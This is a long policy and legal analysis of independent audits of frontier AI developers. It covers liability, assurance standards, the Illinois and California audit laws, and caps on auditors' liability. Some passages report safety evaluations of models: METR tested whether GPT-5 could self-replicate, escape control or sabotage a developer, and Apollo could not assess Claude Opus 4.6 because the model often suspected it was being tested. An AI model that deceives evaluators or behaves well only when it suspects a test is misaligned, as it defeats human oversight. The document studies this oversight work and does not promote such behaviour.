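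OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon also need an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, with extra duties applying from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The first audit is due within a year of those duties taking effect. The auditor will have to say, with reasonable assurance, whether OpenAI assessed and reduced risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and threats to public security. The opinion won't cover OpenAI's whole safety framework.

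### The seven episodes compared

| Episode | Providers' exposure | What providers did | Do missing criteria explain it? | What the episode can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings, 2010 | Lost their exemption from expert liability | Refused consent within days but kept publishing ratings | Hardly, as they kept rating bonds | New liability alone can keep an opinion out of a prospectus, at least when refusing is cheap |
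| Year 2000 readiness, 1998 | Ordinary liability for a public report | Offered agreed-upon procedures within months | Partly, but some of the claims were precise | A profession can swap opinions for a list of checks; the motive stays unclear |
| Interim reviews and comfort letters | No expert liability for reviews; comfort letters go only to underwriters | Signed routinely for decades | No | Limited assurance can flourish when exposure matches the work |
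| SEC climate rule, 2024 | Exemption for limited assurance only | Signed nothing, as the rule never operated | Unknown | A regulator expected liability to deter providers |
| EU sustainability reports | Mostly national law | Gave limited assurance, as the law asked | Perhaps in part | Clients' unwillingness to pay can keep assurance weak |
| Internal control audits, from 2004 | Full expert liability | Signed thousands of strong opinions, for high fees | No, as criteria already existed | Expert liability need not prevent strong opinions when criteria exist and refusal costs the firm a client |
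| Digital Services Act audits, from 2024 | National law, no special claim | Gave reasonable assurance but withheld some conclusions during investigations | Yes for the comments on open-ended duties; no for the withheld conclusions | Firms will sign on risk management, though vague criteria narrow what they examine |

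## What assessors of frontier AI developers sign today and what new laws will ask

The firms that audit large platforms under the Digital Services Act work to an assurance standard, so their reports state how much assurance they give. Most outside assessors of frontier developers publish something closer to a research review, and readers have to infer the level of assurance from the wording. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

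### Reviews by specialist testers

METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR considered whether the model could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself and escaping human control, or sabotaging an AI developer, and concluded that this seemed unlikely. It ran its own tests but also relied on a list of assurances from OpenAI about the model and its development. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

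In October 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models to be very low, though not negligible. METR agreed with the overall judgement but disputed parts of the reasoning.

These conclusions are bolder than an accountant's in one respect, because they are positive public statements of how dangerous a model is, although nobody has agreed what counts as "unlikely" or "very low". A provider working under ISAE 3000 would have to consider whether other competent examiners would reach much the same conclusion, and would probably decline the engagement. METR gives its readers an expert judgement with no stated level of assurance.

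Apollo Research, a London organisation, tests whether models deceive people. In 2024 it thought that OpenAI's o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through deception, but added that its tests were not designed to assess that risk directly. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice.

In February 2026 Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Claude often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real behaviour without many more experiments. An accountant in this position would disclaim a conclusion for lack of evidence. A cap on damages would not have helped, because Apollo would still not have known whether the model behaved well only when it suspected a test.

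### Certificates and accountants' reports

Certifiers and accountants sign more formal documents about narrower subjects. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified it against the standard. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. It states that the company's management system conforms to the standard but does not certify any model, so a developer could follow a conforming process and still release something dangerous.

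In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives reasonable assurance about a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, using the AICPA's criteria. In the fuller version, Type 2, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period of months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both obtained Type 2 reports. The accountant restricts use of the report to the company, its customers and others who know enough to interpret it.

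Accountants are therefore already willing to sign positive opinions on some controls at frontier developers. SOC 2 has both settled criteria and restricted readers, so one cannot tell from it which matters more to their willingness. Some of the controls may also protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. But a SOC 2 examination does not cover whether the developer properly tests its models for dangerous capabilities, which is the main subject of a safety framework.

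The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) all sell what they call AI assurance, which ranges from advice on controls to formal attestation. None appears to have published a reasonable assurance opinion on whether a frontier developer followed its safety framework, though they may have given such opinions privately.

| Document | Claim covered | Conclusion | Main limits | Readers |
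|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | The model could cause a catastrophe in one of three ways | Unlikely; no stated level of assurance | Relied partly on OpenAI's assurances; OpenAI approved the text | Public |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | The risk is very low | Agreed overall; no stated level of assurance | Disputed parts of the argument | Public |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Whether the model is deceptive | None | Too little useful evidence without more experiments | Public, through Anthropic |
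| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The management system conforms to the standard | Positive statement of conformity | Certifies no model | Public |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Controls over security and similar matters worked during the period | Reasonable assurance | Covers only the chosen criteria | Restricted |

METR and Apollo do not cite liability as the reason for the limits in these reviews. Their contracts might reveal more, but developers and assessors generally keep contracts private, so outsiders cannot see whether a developer has promised to pay an assessor's legal costs or whether the two have agreed to limit damages.

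### What the assessors could pay

METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the philanthropic Audacious Project. In 2025 it said it had not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. The Illinois law counts property damage as catastrophic when it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. If METR had saved the whole $17 million, it could pay about 1.7% of a $1 billion loss.

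The Big Four are thousands of times larger than METR. Deloitte reported worldwide revenue of $70.5 billion for its 2025 financial year, and KPMG, the smallest of the four, reported about $40 billion. These figures overstate what a claimant could collect, because each network consists of legally separate national firms and partners take out most of the profit every year. Even so, each network's American firm has far more to lose than METR.

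The assessors with the least money publish the broadest conclusions about catastrophic risk, while the richest firms report only on controls and management systems. Shavell's model of judgment-proof parties predicts something like this. But METR also employs people who know how to test dangerous capabilities, and researchers routinely publish uncertain conclusions, whereas accountants have to follow standards that require suitable criteria. If a small accounting firm with few assets also refused to say whether a model was dangerous, professional standards would be a better explanation than wealth.

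The people who assess AI models describe a different worry, about their relationship with developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

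A legal cap would not relieve that pressure, because it comes from the client rather than from people harmed by a wrong opinion. Client pressure would tend to make reports too lenient, much as prosecutors say happened at Brumadinho, while fear of lawsuits by outsiders would make them more guarded. An evaluator facing both might write a vague report, which would offend the client less and give a plaintiff less to quote.

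### The audit that Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the act's audit requirement as the first of its kind in an American state. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

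The audit covers section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as how it sets risk thresholds and protects unreleased weights. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and send the state its summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. An auditor can check most of this against records, because the developer writes the framework and the auditor does not have to decide whether it is strict enough.

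Section 10 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an audit of the whole section would seem to cover that rule. To apply it, an auditor might need to judge how large the risk is, which METR does and accountants avoid. The Act excuses a developer for a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not give auditors the same defence.

The auditor's report has to include:

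- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the methods used, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit".

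The Act does not define "substantially complied". Suppose a developer's framework requires 40 evaluations before a model's release, and staff run 39 but skip the one for cyberattacks. One auditor might find that the developer substantially complied, but with a material deviation. Another might think the missing test was too important for the developer to have substantially complied. The state could reduce such disagreement by publishing examples, without changing anyone's liability.

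While the Illinois bill was in committee, a representative of TechNet, a trade association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. In the same hearings, the Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments clarified who could be an auditor.

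The auditor must now have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. That wording suits an accounting firm that hires specialists. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who supports the bill, said people broadly expected developers might use the Big Four, and that METR and other small research groups were also possible. If KPMG signed and METR did the testing under contract, KPMG would bear most of the potential liability to outsiders for a judgement that METR was better qualified to make.

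Apart from the risk of lawsuits, business ties could reduce the number of rich firms available to audit AI developers. The Act bars an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other, but does not say whether a commercial alliance counts. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's products, and Deloitte announced a large deployment of Anthropic's models in 2025. A firm might also refuse an audit because it earns more from its alliance with the developer.

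### Which level of assurance the Act implies

The Act requires the auditor to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not mention reasonable or limited assurance. In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards govern audits of financial statements and require the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance. But work on whether a company obeyed a law normally falls under the AICPA's attestation standards, which also allow weaker engagements. Specialist testers have no auditing standards that are as widely accepted.

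The required finding fits reasonable assurance best. An auditor that says only that nothing came to its attention does not clearly describe whether the developer complied, and one that reports agreed-upon checks without a conclusion does not describe compliance at all. Accountants may have even less choice, because the AICPA's standards have long barred them from giving limited assurance on compliance with a law or on internal controls. They would have to either examine the developer and give a positive opinion or carry out agreed-upon checks, which probably would not satisfy the Act.

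A specialist tester has no accounting licence that requires it to follow those standards. It might call its work an audit, find substantial compliance, and support the finding with much less evidence than an accountant would need. Illinois could then receive reports that use the same statutory phrase but rest on very different amounts of work.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and copying and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor that later has to prove in court that it was careful will want its own copies. The restrictions may also prevent an accountant from documenting its work as its standards require.

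The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not state which period the report must cover. The duty to follow a framework under the Act begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an audit in early 2028 would have little compliance to examine. The first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Claims against an Illinois auditor

The Act does not cap the damages an auditor may owe or penalise an auditor for a bad report. Its civil penalties apply to developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can seek them.

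Under section 25(d), nothing in the Act creates a private right of action for violations of it, so a person harmed by model X cannot sue an auditor simply for breaching the Act. But under section 30, the Act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so section 25(d) almost certainly does not bar claims for negligence, fraud or breach of contract. An injured person might also cite the Act's reference to auditing standards as evidence of how careful the auditor should have been.

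Another Illinois statute, the Public Accounting Act, could matter more because it limits claims against licensed accountants by people who did not hire them. Unless the accountant committed fraud or an intentional misrepresentation, these people must show that the accountant knew a primary aim of the client was to benefit or influence them. A court would have to decide whether a safety audit counts as an accountant's professional service. If it does, an accounting firm could have more protection than a specialist tester that signed the same report, because the tester would depend on the ordinary rules of negligence.

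The report's wording matters because the developer must publish a redacted copy, along with its own high-level summary of the findings, within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state. In the example with 39 evaluations, if the auditor describes the missing test but the developer redacts that passage for security reasons, the public may see only "substantially complied". The auditor's contract should therefore give it the right to review the summary and redactions before publication.

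Signing by name adds a personal risk, given how mock jurors reacted to partners who did so. The word "certifying" could also make a finding look like a statement of fact, which *Ultramares* treats more strictly than an opinion. A careful lead auditor would say which findings are opinions and state the evidence behind them.

The state will exempt any copies it holds of the full report and the auditor's working papers from public records requests, but someone could still demand the papers in a lawsuit. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and litigation, and suggests they review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A developer's lawyers may therefore want less in writing than the auditor, which wants a full record to defend itself.

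Illinois does not require the auditor to let the developer cite its report in a registration statement. An auditor could sign the report for the state but refuse consent to be named as an expert, as the rating agencies did in 2010. That refusal would again suggest that expert liability was the reason.

### When no auditor will sign

The Act makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a willing auditor. In the earlier worked example, a provider with $10 billion to lose would need to charge at least $54 million. A developer that refused to pay would risk a penalty of $1 million for the first missed audit and up to $3 million for another. Even a fee of several million dollars that included little for liability could exceed the penalty.

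OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and either would be embarrassed to skip the audit. But the low penalties limit how much a developer will pay to cover an auditor's legal risk. If wealthy audit firms quote very high fees, developers will probably turn to auditors with fewer assets to lose, and the Act does not require auditors to hold minimum assets or insurance.

A negative finding under the Act does not stop the developer from using or selling a model, so an auditor could argue that it had no power to prevent an injury.

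### California's register of auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires anyone conducting a covered audit from 2029 to be registered with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An executive order later that month directed officials to set up the register during 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither AB 1405 nor SB 813, a companion law on standards for auditors, requires developers to buy an audit.

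A registered auditor must give its client a report with the results, the evidence for them and a signed statement that it followed the law. The report must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. This should help an auditor that lacks evidence disclose the gap instead of withdrawing, and clear limits make it harder for a reader to claim that the auditor promised more than it did. The law does not specify whether the assurance should be reasonable or limited.

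A licensed accountant counts as meeting the auditor law's detailed rules on reports and independence if they follow the AICPA's attestation standards and code of conduct, as well as California accountancy law. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the auditor law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Other auditors found to have broken it can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general.

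This is a form of deemed compliance, so accountants do not have to satisfy two sets of rules. It is not a safe harbour from lawsuits, and AB 1405 does not cap damages. A client or an injured person can still sue an accountant that misses an obvious fault, though the accountant can cite established standards in its defence.

California's AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or removing material. Developers operating in both states will probably want one audit to serve in both. The developer and the auditor could resolve the conflict by having an independent party keep a sealed copy of the evidence. Otherwise, a California auditor might refuse the work because it could not lawfully complete its file.

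In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, four trade associations representing developers, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wanted AI auditors to face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. They also wanted standards that would let shareholders, the public and courts rely on audit reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) cites the letter in concluding that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may do them and what standards apply.

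That is some evidence for the criteria explanation over the liability one, but the associations represent companies that auditors would examine, and demanding perfect standards can delay a law. Their request would also let more people rely on an opinion. Standards clear enough for courts to apply would reduce uncertainty for auditors, but wider reliance would increase the possible damages.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

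On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work as intended, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. National Law Review points out that the accord does not set qualifications, testing methods or independence rules for the outside auditor, or require anyone to publish the reports.

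The private report to the board does the most to limit the auditor's liability, because an auditor that writes only for the board can exclude reliance by investors and customers and negotiate limits with the developer. The subject matter also resembles that of a SOC 2 examination or an audit of internal controls, so an accounting firm could plausibly give reasonable assurance once the developer replaces the vague standard "working as intended" with a written description of what each control should do.

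From 2028, the accord and the Illinois Act could let readers compare private and public reports by the same firm. If a firm told a developer's board, with reasonable assurance, that the release controls worked, but would not say so in the public Illinois report for the same period, the reason would probably be fear of claims by third parties. The firm might also worry about public criticism.

Developers have also promised assessors closer access. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could watch decisions as staff make them and read internal logs without waiting for the developer to select them. This could supply much of the evidence now missing for a claim that the developer followed its release procedure.

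It also makes some statements riskier. An outsider who spends three weeks with a model can honestly say that no problem came to its attention. An evaluator who has worked on site all year takes a greater risk in saying so, because it has seen many more warnings and a plaintiff will look for one it failed to pursue. Permanent staff may also become friendly with the people they assess. The evaluator would need a clear agreement on what it must monitor and whom it must tell about a problem.

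The Assembly committee's analysis summarises a more detailed proposal that Anthropic had published in June. Developers would regularly engage an independent evaluator to review their latest risk report and publish its view of the evidence, reasoning and redactions. The evaluator would say whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the level of risk. It could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be mostly free to criticise.

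This is close to what METR did in 2025. A public disagreement can be useful to regulators without being an assurance opinion, and a government could require evaluators to publish their disagreements before anyone agrees on criteria for catastrophic risk. But if an evaluator did not object to Anthropic's risk estimate, readers might take that as approval, even if the evaluator had too little evidence to disagree.

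### Proposals for licensed verifiers

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. The Assembly committee's analysis says a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organisations, set rules for their work and discipline them. The center would also receive their findings and could refer problems to the attorney general.

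The verifiers would check compliance with the law and assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk reduction were adequate. Assessing adequacy is much harder than making the Illinois finding. An auditor can compare 39 completed evaluations with the 40 that a framework requires, but would need outside criteria to decide whether 40 were enough. Federal standards could supply some of those criteria, and a federal licence would show that a verifier was qualified.

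A federal law would not automatically replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal regime that the state has designated, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the regime must match Illinois's requirements for risk assessment and independent audits. This option protects the developer, and only to the extent that the developer meets the federal rules.

California may move sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released a report he had commissioned two months earlier with advice from four outside experts. It recommends baseline state standards and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan that also aims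 to ensure auditors assess risks accurately instead of performing "regulatory theater".

The report recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill, CalMatters reported. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. Assignment would address the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor would not depend on a developer's goodwill for its next contract.

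Having the state assign auditors would also change their legal position. A firm that chooses its clients can avoid a developer with poor records and can insist on a limit on damages before taking the job. If the state assigned the work and set the terms, the firm might lose both protections. But it would have a stronger case for statutory protection than a firm that accepted a risky client for a high fee. The main recommendations that the governor's office and CalMatters list do not include a limit on auditors' liability.

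The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. If a court orders disclosure of what outside assessors told OpenAI, other assessors will see how their own reports might look after an accident. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

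## Liability caps, safe harbours and insurance for AI auditors

Neither the Illinois Act nor California's AB 1405 limits the damages an AI auditor can owe. Brundage and colleagues think some protection may be necessary because auditors usually have much less money than developers or insurers, and a claim could be far out of proportion to their fee and their part in the harm. Auditors might therefore reasonably decline to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent examination would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues also have in mind lawsuits by developers whose share price fell after an auditor's honest report.

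They recommend a safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. They also warn against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm within the scope of the audit.

### Whether auditors need protecting

The economic models only partly support this argument, because an auditor with few assets has little to lose. Such an auditor would turn down risky work only if it feared ruin, not just a large bill. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR and Apollo, which would benefit from a safe harbour but should also know what deters assessors.

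By contrast, the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations want negligent auditors to face legal consequences, according to a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer that loses customers over a careless report will want to be able to sue someone. Brundage and colleagues see that kind of lawsuit as a threat to honest auditors.

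Scholl fears in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors will be too lenient. He argues that if developers can choose among competing verifiers, the verifiers will do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and cost. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that disliked one agency's rating of a package of loans could take it to another. The rating agencies' penalties came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl also cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a $745,000 fine.

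The agencies gave those ratings while SEC Rule 436(g) exempted them from expert liability. The exemption removed one of the few deterrents to bad ratings, though it may not have caused them. Scholl notes that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around but also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods.

A cap on auditors' liability is much easier to defend if the developer's liability stays intact. Suppose a wrong opinion on model X contributes to $10 billion of losses and the law limits the auditor's share to $20 million. Victims can still recover the full $10 billion from the developer if it is liable and solvent. The cap leaves them short only if the developer is bankrupt, has legal protection of its own, or did nothing that makes it liable.

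### Germany's statutory cap

Germany has limited auditors' liability by statute for decades. The current limits, in section 323 of its Commercial Code, date from July 2021, a year after the payments company Wirecard collapsed with about €2 billion missing from its balance sheet. Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) explains that the limit was previously €4 million for an audit of a listed company and €1 million for other audits. It applied even if the auditor was grossly negligent, but not if the breach was intentional.

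| Company audited | Limit for ordinary negligence | Limit for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | €16 million | None |
| Unlisted bank or insurer | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other company | €1.5 million | €12 million |

Liability is still unlimited for an auditor that deliberately breaches its duties, and the auditor and the company cannot agree on a lower cap by contract. Glass Lewis points out that shareholders generally cannot claim, because the statute gives the claim to the company. But a German ruling, in translation from the University of Texas School of Law, leaves room for a contractual claim by an outsider if the auditor clearly understood that someone would use its work to win that outsider's trust. This is close to the American rule for known recipients.

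The exception for gross negligence may matter more than the amounts. If a law for AI auditors used the German terms for listed companies, the provider in the earlier worked example would expect to lose less than $100,000 to ordinary negligence claims. But if courts judged one in five of its negligent errors to be gross, it would have a 0.1% chance of facing an unlimited claim. With damages of $10 billion, that is an expected loss of $10 million, five times its margin. A firm with billions to lose would still refuse to give the opinion, especially as nobody knows yet what gross negligence means in an AI safety audit. Legislators would have to either set a higher fixed limit for gross negligence, like Germany's €32 million, or risk the cap making no difference to rich firms' decisions.

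Austria also caps auditors' liability, at €2 million to €12 million depending on the audited company's size, according to the text of the law on JUSLINE. The cap does not apply if the auditor knew, or was grossly negligent in not knowing, that it was biased or disqualified from the audit. A similar condition for AI auditors would deny protection to a firm that hid its business ties with the developer.

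Section 323 covers legally required audits of accounts, so a voluntary opinion on a safety framework would probably fall outside it. German firms limit their liability for such work by contract. Where no other limit applies, the terms of the audit firm PKF Fasselt (2024) cap liability at €10 million for a single loss and €12.5 million for a series of losses.

Under a low statutory cap, the company and its creditors absorb most of the loss. Germany's old €4 million limit was about 0.2% of the money missing at Wirecard. It is less clear that a cap makes auditors less careful, because they still face other penalties. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY, Wirecard's auditor, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. Losing that business probably cost EY far more than the fine. AI auditors currently have no regulator with a comparable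 record. Baker McKenzie doubted that the higher German limits that replaced the old one would prevent another scandal, and warned that insurers might charge much more or hesitate to cover the risk.

### Limits by agreement in Britain and Australia

British law generally forbids a company from exempting the auditor of its accounts from liability for negligence. The Companies Act 2006 created an exception, the liability limitation agreement, which covers one financial year, needs shareholder approval, and must be disclosed in the accounts. A court can raise the limit if it is lower than the court considers fair and reasonable.

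Hardly any listed company has signed an agreement limiting its auditor's liability. Shareholders gain little by giving up part of a claim, and the SEC's rules on auditor independence are an obstacle for companies with shares registered in the United States. Auditors also needed these agreements less than they claimed, since *Caparo* already protects them from claims by most outsiders. When a limit requires the client's consent, the client may refuse, particularly if another auditor will do the work without it.

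A British provider of a voluntary AI safety opinion could instead negotiate a liability cap in its contract. But under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot limit by contract its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A patient harmed by model X would not have signed the contract in any case.

Under Australia's professional standards legislation, an association of accountants, engineers or other professionals can apply for a scheme that caps its members' liability. In return, members must carry insurance or hold assets up to the cap, and the association must manage risks and handle complaints. In recent versions of the scheme for chartered accountants, the cap on audit work rises with the fee, up to A$75 million. The schemes do not limit liability for death, personal injury, fraud or breach of trust.

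This arrangement at least provides money to pay claims on each opinion, which a cap alone does not. Clients and investors bear losses above the limit, and the association gives members a reason to be careful even when they are insured. Because the arrangement excludes personal injury, AI auditors would still face the liability that seems hardest to price. They also have no established association to run such a scheme, although accounting firms could extend theirs.

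### The European recommendation and American objections

In June 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit the liability of auditors of listed companies, except for intentional breaches. It suggested a cap set as a fixed amount or by a formula, proportionate liability, or an agreement between company and auditor that shareholders approve and courts can review. The Commission worried that one very large claim could force out of the market one of the few firms able to audit large companies. The recommendation was not binding, and national rules still differ widely.

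Proportionate liability does less than a cap to prevent ruin. If a court finds an auditor 10% responsible for losses of $10 billion, the auditor owes $1 billion, which would bankrupt it if it had only $100 million. But the auditor's share rises with its fault, so it has a reason to be careful as long as it can pay. If the developer is bankrupt, the victims lose the developer's share.

American regulators object to a different remedy, in which the client agrees to cover the auditor's losses. The SEC does not consider an accountant independent if an audit client promises to indemnify the accountant against its own negligence. In 2006 the federal banking regulators warned banks that such promises in their audit contracts could be unsafe and unsound. An auditor that knows its client will pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. It also has a financial interest in keeping the client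 solvent and staying on good terms with it.

These rules concern audits of accounts, so they do not directly prevent a private developer from indemnifying a firm that only tests its models. Such an indemnity is attractive because a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay claims that would destroy the tester. Victims lose nothing while the developer can pay, and they have another source of money if it can't. But the tester would have almost no financial reason to be careful, and an accident that bankrupts the developer might also make the indemnity worthless.

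A developer could reduce the problem by having the tester bear the first part of any loss, say $5 million, and indemnifying it only above that amount and not for gross negligence. The SEC's objection would probably still apply if the tester belonged to the firm that audits the developer's accounts, which may be another reason to use separate firms.

### Safe harbours for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors and researchers who test under disclosed rules, report their findings responsibly, and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. It would protect them from lawsuits over authorised testing and from account suspensions by developers. A court could decide afterwards whether they had met the conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law, for example by promising not to retaliate against testers.

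Those conditions suit a tester worried about punishment by the developer better than a provider worried about lawsuits from outsiders. A provider could test under disclosed rules, keep every secret, and still carelessly overlook a missing evaluation. Protecting testers from the developer doesn't settle whether a patient's family can sue the provider over that mistake.

Protecting assessors from liability to the developer is the easier of the two protections to justify. If an honest report wrongly states that staff skipped an evaluation, the developer bears the loss. But the developer agreed to the examination, knows where the records are, and can point out the error before publication if given the chance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The main danger is that protected assessors might check negative findings less carefully. A safe harbour could reduce this danger by requiring assessors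 to send the developer a draft and correct proven mistakes.

Protection from outsiders' claims needs a clearer standard than good faith. Under a pure good-faith test, an auditor that sincerely trusted the developer and never opened its logs would owe an injured patient nothing. If the law instead required compliance with best practice, a court would have to decide what a competent auditor should have done. Courts ask nearly the same question in ordinary negligence cases, so the auditor would gain little and would still have to pay lawyers.

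A legislature could avoid this by letting a regulator approve specific procedures in advance. The provider would then show that it had followed the approved steps, kept its evidence, disclosed any gaps and had no conflict of interest. Outsiders would bear losses that the approved procedure was too weak to prevent, unless they could recover them from the developer. Providers would follow the steps carefully but have little reason to go beyond them, even if they noticed a new danger. The conditions could sensibly include the rule for limited assurance, which requires providers to do more work when something looks wrong.

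### How California's SB 813 changed

Much of the political argument about safe harbours has concerned developers, who would receive legal protection in return for an audit. An early version of SB 813 went furthest in offering this protection. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the private organisations that would certify AI models under it, according to an April 2025 analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee.

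| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit does in a lawsuit | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant acted intentionally | On the committee's reading, any party |
| Amendments of April 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome | The developer |
| Law of September 2026 | Is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case | Whichever side the evidence favours |

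The Senate committee gave the example of a company that runs self-driving cars on certified software. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer. The careless certifier would only have lost its official status.

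This is a clear example of the liability gap. The bill's wording did not limit the defence to developers, so a certifier could perhaps have defended itself with the certificate it had carelessly issued. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, opposed the bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good independent standards. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, complaining about unclear terms such as "heightened care".

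The April amendments protected only developers. Certifiers would then have faced more legal risk, because a family that could not overcome the presumption in a suit against the developer might have sued the certifier instead. A safe harbour for developers can therefore make auditors less willing to sign. Brundage and colleagues think such protection is easiest to justify when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that best practice could not have prevented, and they warn against giving developers broad protection in return for shallow audits.

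By July 2026 the Assembly committee's amendments had replaced the presumption with the clause on relevance, which the enacted text of SB 813 keeps. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may accept payment from the developer at market rates, but not if it depends on the result.

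The clause applies when someone claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. It does not mention claims against the auditor. An honest audit can help a careful developer, a bad one can help the plaintiff, and the judge can decide how much weight to give either. The clause does not take away anyone's claim, but it gives developers a stronger reason to produce audits in court, where lawyers will look for the auditor's mistakes.

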